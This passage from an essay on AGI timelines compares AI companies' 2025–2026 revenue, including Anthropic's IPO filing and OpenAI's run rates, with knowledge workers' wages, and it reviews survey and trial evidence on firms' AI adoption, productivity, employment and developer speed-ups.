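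Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether something that succeeded in a simulation would also succeed in reality. Some information doesn't exist until customers make choices, so if people haven't yet formed a preference between two products, no amount of reasoning can reveal which one they will buy.

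Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A sealed laboratory might produce models that appear superintelligent on its own tests but fail outside it. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will depend on slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy.

But superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. A new graduate at a drone company has never practised designing drones for a war, and she learns by working with people who have. An AI that could learn the way she does would meet many definitions of AGI before it had designed anything. Reed answers that researchers can't develop such an AI without varied real problems to test it on.

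However, laboratories already have some variety in the problems they can use. They can develop a learning method on one set of games, software projects and scientific data, then test it on kinds of problems they held back. This wouldn't prove that the method works in an office, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success, but it would reveal whether the method works only on the kinds of problems used to develop it.

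Laboratories can also learn from the economy. Hundreds of millions of people use their products, and some customers will share what they know for a discount. Reed himself suggests that AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get the experience. A few dozen firms could provide a lot of practice without visibly affecting national productivity.

So Reed gives a good reason to expect that AGI will need real workplaces, but a weaker reason to expect that it will need most of them. If he is right that models improve by being used, weak sales today would slow the technology as well as the profits from it.

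### From mathematics and code to other jobs

The economist Robin Hanson asks whether an AI that became brilliant at mathematics and programming could easily learn other jobs. People who are good at mathematics can usually learn many hard jobs. But a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold the world their advice wouldn't get rich, because demand for the advice is too low and mathematical skill doesn't improve other work enough.

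Hanson thinks the answer depends on what makes people smart. They may know a few general methods that help with everything, or their brains may just be better at applying many separate skills. He thinks the second is more likely, and that even a sudden, large gain in mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy.

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, has a similar doubt about intelligence explosions. He told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that using the term is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when agriculture, transport, law and finance also had to change. He still expects explosive economic growth eventually, but disagrees that intelligence alone would cause it.

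Hanson also observes that total pay for software engineers hasn't noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This is weak evidence so far. Capable coding agents had been in wide use for only about a year when he wrote, and many employers hadn't yet been through a round of pay reviews and hiring plans since adopting them. AI could also reduce total pay if employers needed fewer engineers for the same work and customers didn't want much more software.

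The people who built the models offer some evidence that skills transfer. Amodei, for example, claims that they are spreading from checkable work to other kinds. METR's assessment isn't enough to confirm this, because its doubling applies to well-specified tasks. The assessment's index may even miss progress in mathematics, where scores haven't sped up much although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But a proof is easy to define and, with the right software, to check, so these successes are weak evidence of whether models can manage a team or keep a client.

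It would be easier to judge whether gains in mathematics and code transfer to other work if METR tested successive internal models on unfamiliar tasks from several occupations and had experienced people assess the results. If the results improved twice as fast as before, Patel's argument from revenue would be much weaker, because a laboratory could be close to AGI before it had much to sell. If only mathematics and code sped up, the lack of revenue from other occupations would still be good evidence that the models can't do that work.

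## What AI companies earn, set against the wages of knowledge workers

When Patel compared AI companies' revenue with knowledge workers' wages in December 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published accounts. Anthropic has since published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. The filing came out on 26 October, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from executives and leaks.

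### The revenue record

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Under US rules, an independent auditor must check the annual accounts in an IPO filing, but doesn't have to check the quarterly accounts or a company's run rate.

| Period | Company | Amount | Measure | Basis |
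|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | $0.04bn | Year's revenue | Audited accounts |
| 2024 | Anthropic | $0.39bn | Year's revenue | Audited accounts |
| 2024 | OpenAI | $6bn | Run rate | Company statement |
| Start of 2025 | Anthropic | $1bn | Run rate | Company statement |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $4.6bn | Year's revenue | Audited accounts |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | $9bn | Run rate | Analysts' report |
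| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20bn | Run rate | Company statement |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6bn | Quarter's revenue | Filing, unaudited |
| April–June 2026 | OpenAI | $6.7bn | Quarter's revenue | Press report |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | $17.0bn | Quarter's revenue | Filing, unaudited |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | Almost $50bn | Run rate | Company statement |
| End of October 2026 | Anthropic | $81bn | Run rate | Filing, unaudited |
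| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | $50bn | Run rate | Unnamed sources |

The early run rates come from The Business Times' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The revenue for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the run rate for October 2026 comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

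Reports of OpenAI's September figure conflicted. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) put it at almost $50 billion. A source told Reuters that the higher number came mainly from an attempt to count revenue as Anthropic does. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves them out. Anthropic's method inflates its figures a little, because its partners keep about 16% of what they sell for it. Half of its 2025 revenue came through them, so they kept about 8% of the total.

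Anthropic's run rates roughly agree with its accounts. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, close to the $71 billion run rate it reported for the end of September. Four times OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is $27 billion, so its sales must have nearly doubled by the end of September for the $50 billion run rate to be right. That is possible, since OpenAI says its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter, but it hasn't published accounts that would confirm this growth.

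### Patel's comparison with newer figures

Patel's gap of four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the two companies' combined run rate of $29 billion at the end of 2025 was about one thousandth of that, a gap of three orders. A gap of four would have required wages of $290 trillion, more than twice the world's output. Patel's figure fits better a year earlier, when the combined run rate was about $7 billion.

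By autumn 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue came to about $131 billion. That sum uses Anthropic's figure for October and OpenAI's figures for September and November, which hardly differed. The table gives revenue as a fraction of knowledge workers' wages under three assumptions.

| Assumed wages of knowledge workers | End of 2024 ($7bn) | End of 2025 ($29bn) | Autumn 2026 ($131bn) |
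|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,430 | 1 in 345 | 1 in 76 |
| $30 trillion | 1 in 4,290 | 1 in 1,030 | 1 in 230 |
| $50 trillion | 1 in 7,140 | 1 in 1,720 | 1 in 380 |

The $50 trillion in the last row is probably too high. World output is a little over $100 trillion, and workers of all kinds receive roughly half of it, so paying knowledge workers $50 trillion would leave very little for farmers, builders and drivers.

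If OpenAI's revenue were counted as $70 billion, as Anthropic might count it, the fraction would change from 1 in 230 to 1 in 200. The total also omits Google, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of its business, and many smaller companies. If Google and these smaller companies together earned half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the fraction would be about 1 in 150. So the gap is much smaller than Patel said, but still enormous.

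The shortfall also shrank by a factor of 4.5 in about ten months. This is a problem for the last step of his argument, which infers a long wait from a large shortfall. Whether revenue can keep growing this fast is a separate question that forecasters have tried to answer.

The total wage bill may be the wrong comparison, because Patel expects employers to spend trillions on AGI rather than the full amount they now pay people. Revenue of $131 billion is about 13% of $1 trillion and about 4% of $3 trillion.

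### Where the money comes from

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models read or write. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) says the company expects these payments to remain the "substantial majority" of its sales. Subscriptions supply much of the rest. Businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work contributed much of the recent growth, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

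It is hard to say how much of this revenue comes from coding. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's revenue run rate passed $2.5 billion within a year of its general release. That figure is a lower bound, because it is old and leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools.

By the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each spent at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and they included more than half of the Fortune 500. But $100,000 is roughly what one well-paid office worker costs, so a company with 50,000 employees could spend that much without changing much of its work.

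At the other extreme, five customers provided around $8.3 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each and about a quarter of the total. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic didn't name them. Few ordinary employers would spend so much on one supplier's models, so some of the five are probably technology companies that build Claude into their own products.

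OpenAI depends more on the public. Its advertising business, launched in 2026, has reached a run rate of $3 billion, about 6% of the total. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so this revenue isn't evidence of whether the models can do a job.

Chat subscriptions alone can't bring AI companies as much money as knowledge workers earn. If each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week in late 2025 paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $192 billion a year. To earn trillions, AI companies would need employers to pay for work done by AI, which employers have only begun to do outside software.

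### Has revenue plateaued?

Hanson wrote in November 2026 that AI firms' revenue from customers had plateaued at levels far below what could justify their spending. OpenAI's revenue does seem to have plateaued. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who put the company's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, nearly 20% below its internal target.

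But Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. OpenAI's was flat, so their combined run rate grew by 8% that month. At that pace, it would multiply by 2.6 in a year. Growth was about half the monthly average of 17% since the end of 2025, though that slowdown is based on only one month.

Anthropic's growth had slowed as well. Its revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 from the first quarter to the second, but only 1.5 from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figure fits that. A shortage of computing power can also slow growth, even when demand is strong. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argued in the spring that Anthropic couldn't keep growing at its first-quarter pace because there wasn't enough computing power to serve its customers.

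OpenAI's revenue growth may have stalled for reasons specific to the company rather than to AI in general. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then levelled off after the poorly received GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also describes strong competition from Anthropic for business customers and growing use of Google's new Neon model. Customers who change their spending within weeks of a new release are clearly not spending a decade reorganising first. This favours Patel's view that better models sell quickly, though it is much easier for a programmer to switch suppliers than for an insurer to rebuild its claims department.

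### When revenue understates value

Customers often pay far less than AI's work is worth to them. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of an hour-long coding task that Claude Code could do for $0.30 when a person would charge $30. Competition, especially from models that anyone can download and run, helps keep prices low.

The fraction of wages that goes to AI companies therefore differs from the fraction of work that AI does. If models did all their work at a tenth of the human price, $131 billion would buy work that used to cost $1.3 trillion, or 4% of a $30 trillion wage bill. At a hundredth of the price, it would buy work equal to 44% of the wage bill, which is clearly far more than AI does today. Much of what customers buy must therefore be work that would not otherwise have been done, or work worth less than the coding example suggests.

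Patel could reasonably reply that AGI might not be cheap. The same essay estimates that the world's AI chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities. A chip that rents for $2 an hour can run about ten of them, so each costs about $0.20 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, all 100 million would cost $40 billion a year. If they could replace office workers, employers would bid for the limited supply, and the essay suggests the price might approach $50 an hour, or $10 trillion a year for all of them. So today's low prices are some evidence that the models can't replace people, as long as chips are scarce.

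Revenue also leaves out the value people get from free use. Economists can estimate this value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a service for a month, or by actually paying some of them to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would want an average of $5 a month each. The benefit would be $48 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI's run rate. Adding it to AI revenue would only raise the total from 1/230 to about 1/170 of the $30 trillion wage bill.

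### When revenue overstates value

Some employers buy AI to find out whether it is useful, and they may stop. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, but so far they have mostly increased it. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means its existing customers now spend around nine times as much as they did before. It is hard to explain such a large increase as trial spending, although start-ups that resell Claude to their own fast-growing customers would also raise the figure.

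Investors may also be covering some of the companies' costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, only about 3% of revenue, so slightly higher prices would have covered its costs if customers had kept buying. Forlini, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. Some of that money pays for research and future computing power, so the figure doesn't prove that OpenAI sells each answer at a loss, but its revenue would be harder to sustain without investors.

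Customers that are AI companies themselves raise a similar doubt. A start-up might use its investors' money to buy $20 of Claude's work and sell it on for $10. Anthropic would record $20 in revenue, twice what the final customer paid. If Anthropic's five largest customers were all start-ups like this and their share of its revenue disappeared, the combined run rate would fall to about $111 billion, or 1/270 of the assumed $30 trillion. That would hardly affect Patel's argument.

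Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) raises the related worry of circular financing. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $220 billion on computing from the two companies. But that spending adds to Amazon's and Google's sales and to Anthropic's costs. The arrangement would inflate Anthropic's revenue only if its backers also bought Claude for reasons other than Claude's usefulness.

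### Capital spending

Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash on property and equipment in the September 2026 quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), a reposted market commentary. At that rate, Microsoft would spend $158 billion in a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in.

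The comparison sounds worse than it is, partly because Microsoft's data centres also serve customers unconnected to either company. Its cloud business, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion that quarter. Equipment also lasts for years. If it lasts five, the $39.4 billion adds only about $2 billion to each quarter's costs. But every further quarter of spending at the same rate adds another $2 billion, so after five years the cost would reach $39.4 billion a quarter, and revenue would need to have grown enough to cover it.

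The AI companies' own spending commitments give a better idea of how much revenue they need. Anthropic expects to incur about $452 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year, while its annual revenue run rate is $81 billion. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which is nearly $190 billion a year and almost four times its run rate. Hanson's claim that revenue is too low to justify the spending is therefore much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Some of the contracts are also flexible. For example, Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027.

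Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a sell-off in AI shares as investors began to doubt that data centres would pay off quickly. The spending and the doubts are both weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. A company might build data centres because it expects AGI or because it expects to sell a lot of coding tools, and in either case, building them two years too early could bankrupt it.

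A crash could still delay AGI by leaving laboratories short of money for computing power, though the effect might take a while to appear. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years if it kept burning $45 billion a year.

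## How many firms use AI, and what it has done to productivity and jobs

AI companies' accounts show what customers spend, but not how many firms use AI or what they gain from it. For American firms, much of the evidence comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each firm is asked to respond once every twelve weeks for a year. Only about one in ten does, but that still gives the Bureau about 20,000 responses every two weeks.

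In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). By late 2025 the share was about 10%. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Because the question changed, the jump doesn't measure growth in AI use. A furniture maker whose accountant uses a chatbot to draft emails would count under the new wording, but probably not under the old one.

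The share of firms using AI has grown since then. It was 19.8% in the survey that ended on 3 May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6% in early October. In the spring, firms had slightly underestimated this growth, expecting about 22% to be using AI by the autumn.

A year earlier, in late 2025, some observers thought adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the Bureau's data that the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. The apparent slowdown didn't last. Under the new question, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

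### "Super Intelligence" and the "do not know" answers

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Census Bureau changed its question for the survey that began on 19 October, adding a note that the technology was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) found that the Bureau also replaced its examples, including machine learning and voice recognition, with phrases such as "SI-powered data analysis".

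In that survey, 13.9% of firms said they didn't know whether they used AI, up from 9.6% two weeks earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share answering "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2%. The Bureau hasn't explained the change, and nobody has shown that the new name caused it.

With about 20,000 answers, chance could move the "yes" share by 0.8 points between two surveys, so the fall of 0.4 points is weak evidence of a real decline. The rise in "do not know" is much too large to be chance, but the "no" share fell by nearly as much, so the rise hardly affects the estimate of how many firms use AI. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27% to 28%.

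### Large and small firms

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones, but the rate doesn't fall steadily with firm size. Willison averaged six surveys up to October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. The rate was lowest among firms with five to nine employees, at 21.1%, and slightly higher among those with one to four, at 23.3%.

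Part of the gap between large and small firms would exist even if AI were equally common in every department. Suppose each department has a 10% chance of using AI, independently of the others. A firm with one department then has a 10% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with five has a 41% chance. Allen (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that a large firm can more easily answer "yes" even though AI matters less to its business.

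Figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, look similar. In 2025, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, as did 52% of firms with at least 250, according to IT-Online's report on the *OECD Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*. The OECD expects this gap to persist to 2030 unless small firms get more support. The obstacles it names are limited finance and skills, legal uncertainty and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. One would expect these obstacles if adoption were lagging, but firms that have never tried a model can't report that it wasn't good enough.

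### How deeply firms use it

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms what they did with AI, and about 117,000 responded. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Production and distribution were among the least common.

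Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. About 15% had trained existing staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

The effect on employees' tasks was also limited. Of the firms using AI, 44% said that it enhanced work an employee already did, 11% that it did something nobody had done before, and 10% that it did something an employee used to do. Another 51.5% chose none of these, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Bonney and her co-authors write that 66% of users rely on AI only to assist with tasks, but that percentage fits the other answers only if it leaves out the firms that reported no effect. If so, it describes about a third of all users.

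Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, the share that said it had replaced a large number of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. The share that said it had replaced a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%.

### Why 24% and 69% can both be right

Yotzov and his co-authors surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 18% at the time, and the gap was even wider when only the survey's American executives were counted. The Census Bureau's figure later rose to 24%, which closes little of the gap.

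| American measure, late 2025 to early 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% |
| Firms using LLMs, weighted by employees (executives' survey) | 54% |
| Firms using any AI, weighted by employees (executives' survey) | 78% |

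Weighting by employment matters because firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but account for 56% of employment. Allen's 78% is the share of workers at firms that use AI in some form, while the Bureau's 18% is the share of firms, with a corner shop counted the same as a supermarket chain.

Allen thinks the results probably diverge mainly because of such differences in samples and in what the surveys count. But weighting firms by employment raises the Bureau's own figure only from 18% to 32%, which explains just 14 of the 60 percentage points.

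The questions probably explain much of the difference. Yotzov's team gave executives a list that included robotics, image processing and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if they ticked anything. A manager might not think of the camera that inspects bottles as AI until she sees image processing on a list. The Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Bureau's form, or may say they use AI because they feel they ought to.

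Workers can also use AI when their employers don't. In the European Union, 65% of public-sector workers use generative AI, but only 19% say their organisation has adopted AI, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). A survey of organisations would miss most of this use.

So reasonable estimates are that 24% of American firms knowingly use AI and that 69% of larger firms use at least one kind of it. Neither figure measures how much they use it. Hours of use are more informative for judging whether the models can do people's jobs, and they are low. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of them didn't use AI at all in a typical week. About 3,000 American employees, answering the same question, averaged 1.8 hours.

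### What executives have seen and expect

More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues calculated average effects by counting a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. On average, productivity rose by 0.29% over the three years, and the effect on employment was almost exactly zero.

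An executive can hardly notice an effect that small, because a firm's sales per employee may move by several per cent in a year with prices, a new competitor or one lost contract. "No effect" is therefore best read as "no effect large enough to notice".

The hours of use lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose people get 25% more done while using AI. An employee who uses it for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week then does the equivalent of 27 extra minutes of work, which adds 1.1% to output. Some of that gain will go to longer breaks or work that nobody needed. This estimate would be too low for agents that work for hours on their own, but few firms outside software were using those in late 2025.

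The executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7% on average. The predicted effects are larger in the United States, at 2.3% and 1.2%. British executives raised their forecast of job cuts from 0.8% to 1.4% in less than a year during 2025. Even the American forecast amounts to less than one percentage point of productivity growth a year, and 60% of executives in the four countries still expect no effect on productivity.

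The executives have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead well, which suggests that they know their businesses, but predicting what an untested technology will do is a different skill. Their employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5% over the same three years.

Studies based on company accounts disagree. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of such research, describes one study of firms in the EU and the United States from 2019 to 2024. In that study, adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly at large firms. The gain came through capital deepening, or more equipment and software per worker. If firms employing a third of the workforce all gained 4%, national productivity would rise by about 1.3%, which would be hard to see over five years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), however, found no consistent link between deeper adoption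 and revenue per employee at America's largest listed companies.

Comparisons like these can mislead in either direction. More productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, which makes AI's effect on productivity look larger than it is. Outside the technology sector, firms with less productive workers may find AI more attractive, which would hide a real gain.

### National productivity

American labour productivity has been growing fairly fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes quarterly growth as an annual rate, so a reported 3.6% means that productivity grew by about 0.9% during the quarter.

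| Period | Growth in output per hour, nonfarm businesses |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year |
| 2024 to 2025, annual averages | 2.2% (first estimate) |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (first estimate) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% annual rate |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% annual rate |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

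The figures for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the rest from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth figures for single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1%. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year before. The Productivity Institute read that quarter as a hint of a better trend, but warned that one quarter isn't enough to establish one.

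Economists disagree about how much of the improvement is due to AI. Brynjolfsson gives AI a large role and claims that the United States has entered a "harvest phase". Mutikani reported for Reuters in January 2026 that the economy was growing quickly but had added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. Economists told her this was partly because trade and immigration policies had reduced both the demand for workers and the supply of them, and partly because firms investing heavily in AI were unsure how many people they would need.

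The timing suggests that AI doesn't explain most of the faster growth. The faster growth is an average that starts at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest year was no faster than that average. The executives' answers also suggest that AI explains only a small part of it. A gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1 points a year, or a seventh of the 0.7 points by which growth since 2019 has exceeded growth in the previous cycle.

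The estimate of a seventh could be too low, because the executives may have missed small gains and because it doesn't cover the models of 2026. But national statistics can't provide a better estimate, because an extra 0.1 or 0.2 points a year from AI is smaller than the Bureau's routine revisions.

### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Stanford University. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. According to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimate that generative AI has cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. They allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, so the result doesn't just reflect bad years at firms with many exposed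 jobs.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots had near-zero effects on earnings and employment in Denmark up to 2024, for both workers and workplaces.

The 2026 surveys agree with the Danish result. In the Census Bureau's supplement, 95.7% of firms using AI said it had made no difference to their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier. Weighting firms by employment barely changes the results, so large employers weren't much more likely than small ones to report cuts.

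These results can be consistent with each other. A firm with 1,000 employees might have 20 who are under 26 and in jobs highly exposed to AI. If AI reduced that group by 16%, the firm would employ about three fewer people, or 0.3% of its workforce. An executive would truthfully report no effect, and the average effect across the whole workplace would be close to zero. British executives who expect AI to reduce their workforce say about two-thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people, which would affect young applicants most.

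Payroll records are detailed enough to detect a change confined to one age group in certain occupations, but they don't show what caused it. If all employers cut back on junior programmers after hiring too many in 2021, the decline would still appear after controlling for changes at individual firms. A fall in young workers' employment relative to older workers' also doesn't prove that total employment fell, since older workers may have gained jobs.

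The Danish study can detect whether people and workplaces fared differently after chatbots arrived. But it ends in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, and it could miss effects too small or too narrow to move an average. The Census Bureau asks firms directly whether AI changed their employment, but the answers are respondents' opinions and show only whether employment rose or fell, not by how much. Bonney and her co-authors found that firms that use AI in more functions, or invest more in using it, report job cuts more often.

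National job figures are even less suited to detecting AI's effects. American executives expect AI to cut their workforces by 1.2% over three years. Across about 160 million jobs, that is some 53,000 a month, or 1% of the roughly 5.4 million people American employers hired in September 2026. Layoffs that month were little changed at 1.6 million, but 53,000 lost jobs would barely show in that total.

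One would expect AI to affect freelance work first, because clients can stop buying without laying anyone off. A study by Teutloff and co-authors found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50% and raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24%. Many clients switched quickly when a model could do a self-contained task and they were free to use it instead.

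### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

Most of these numbers fit both explanations of AI's limited economic value. A firm may use a chatbot for emails whether or not the model could do a whole job, so the rise to 24% is weak evidence for either. We would expect tiny average gains equally if models were capable but firms hadn't reorganised around them, or if models could do only parts of each job. Measured productivity could even fall during the investment phase of a J-curve.

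The explanations predict different results for firms that have reorganised their work around AI. If adoption is lagging, the 64% of users that changed nothing should see little benefit, while those that built new workflows should pull ahead. If the models lack essential abilities, even firms that reorganise should gain only modestly. The Census Bureau's data lean towards a lag, since firms that use AI more broadly and invest more in it also report better commercial performance. But thriving firms have more money to spend on new tools, and the Bureau replaces its sample every year, so it can't follow the same firms for long enough to tell whether the AI use or the better performance came first.

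Hours of use, however, suggest that chatbots cannot yet do most of employees' work. Many employees can open a chatbot without waiting for procurement or a redesign of their department, as public-sector workers in Europe evidently do. If it could do most of their work, an average of 1.8 hours of use a week would be surprisingly low. Fear of being caught and lack of practice may explain some of this, but they seem unlikely to explain nearly all of it. The freelance results support the same conclusion.

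Yotzov and his co-authors plan to repeat their survey twice a year, but firms are gaining experience while the models improve. An average across thousands of firms can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of better models unless the survey also records which model each firm used, for how long, and what the firm changed.

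## Whether the models or the firms hold back results at work

Studies of individual workplaces may distinguish slow adoption from missing abilities better than national surveys can. One useful observation would be how well new firms do. Firms founded around AI agents should get the full value of the models if old software and habits are holding results back, but they will run into the same limits as old firms if the models lack abilities the work requires.

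Evidence could also come from firms that switch to a better model and change nothing else. A quick improvement in results would suggest that the old model was the constraint. If results barely changed, the obstacle would probably be something in the firm.

The work left over for people is also evidence of whether the model or the firm is holding back results. A more reliable model would free people who spend their time finding and fixing a model's errors, but not people who are waiting for a manager's decision or for another department.

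Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming.

### Programmers who only felt faster

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

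The trial is now dated, since its participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their projects unusually well, which left the AI little to add. But the gap between their estimates of the time AI saved them and the measured effect is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people for such estimates.

METR later repeated the study with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that these models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers refused to join the study or left certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

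A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If she keeps those four out of the study, the trial will find no benefit. Random assignment can't correct this, because she chose the tasks before they were assigned. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its raw data suggest. Many developers now also run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done.

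### Twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging adds it to the main program. The company did not limit how much AI its developers used.

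| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
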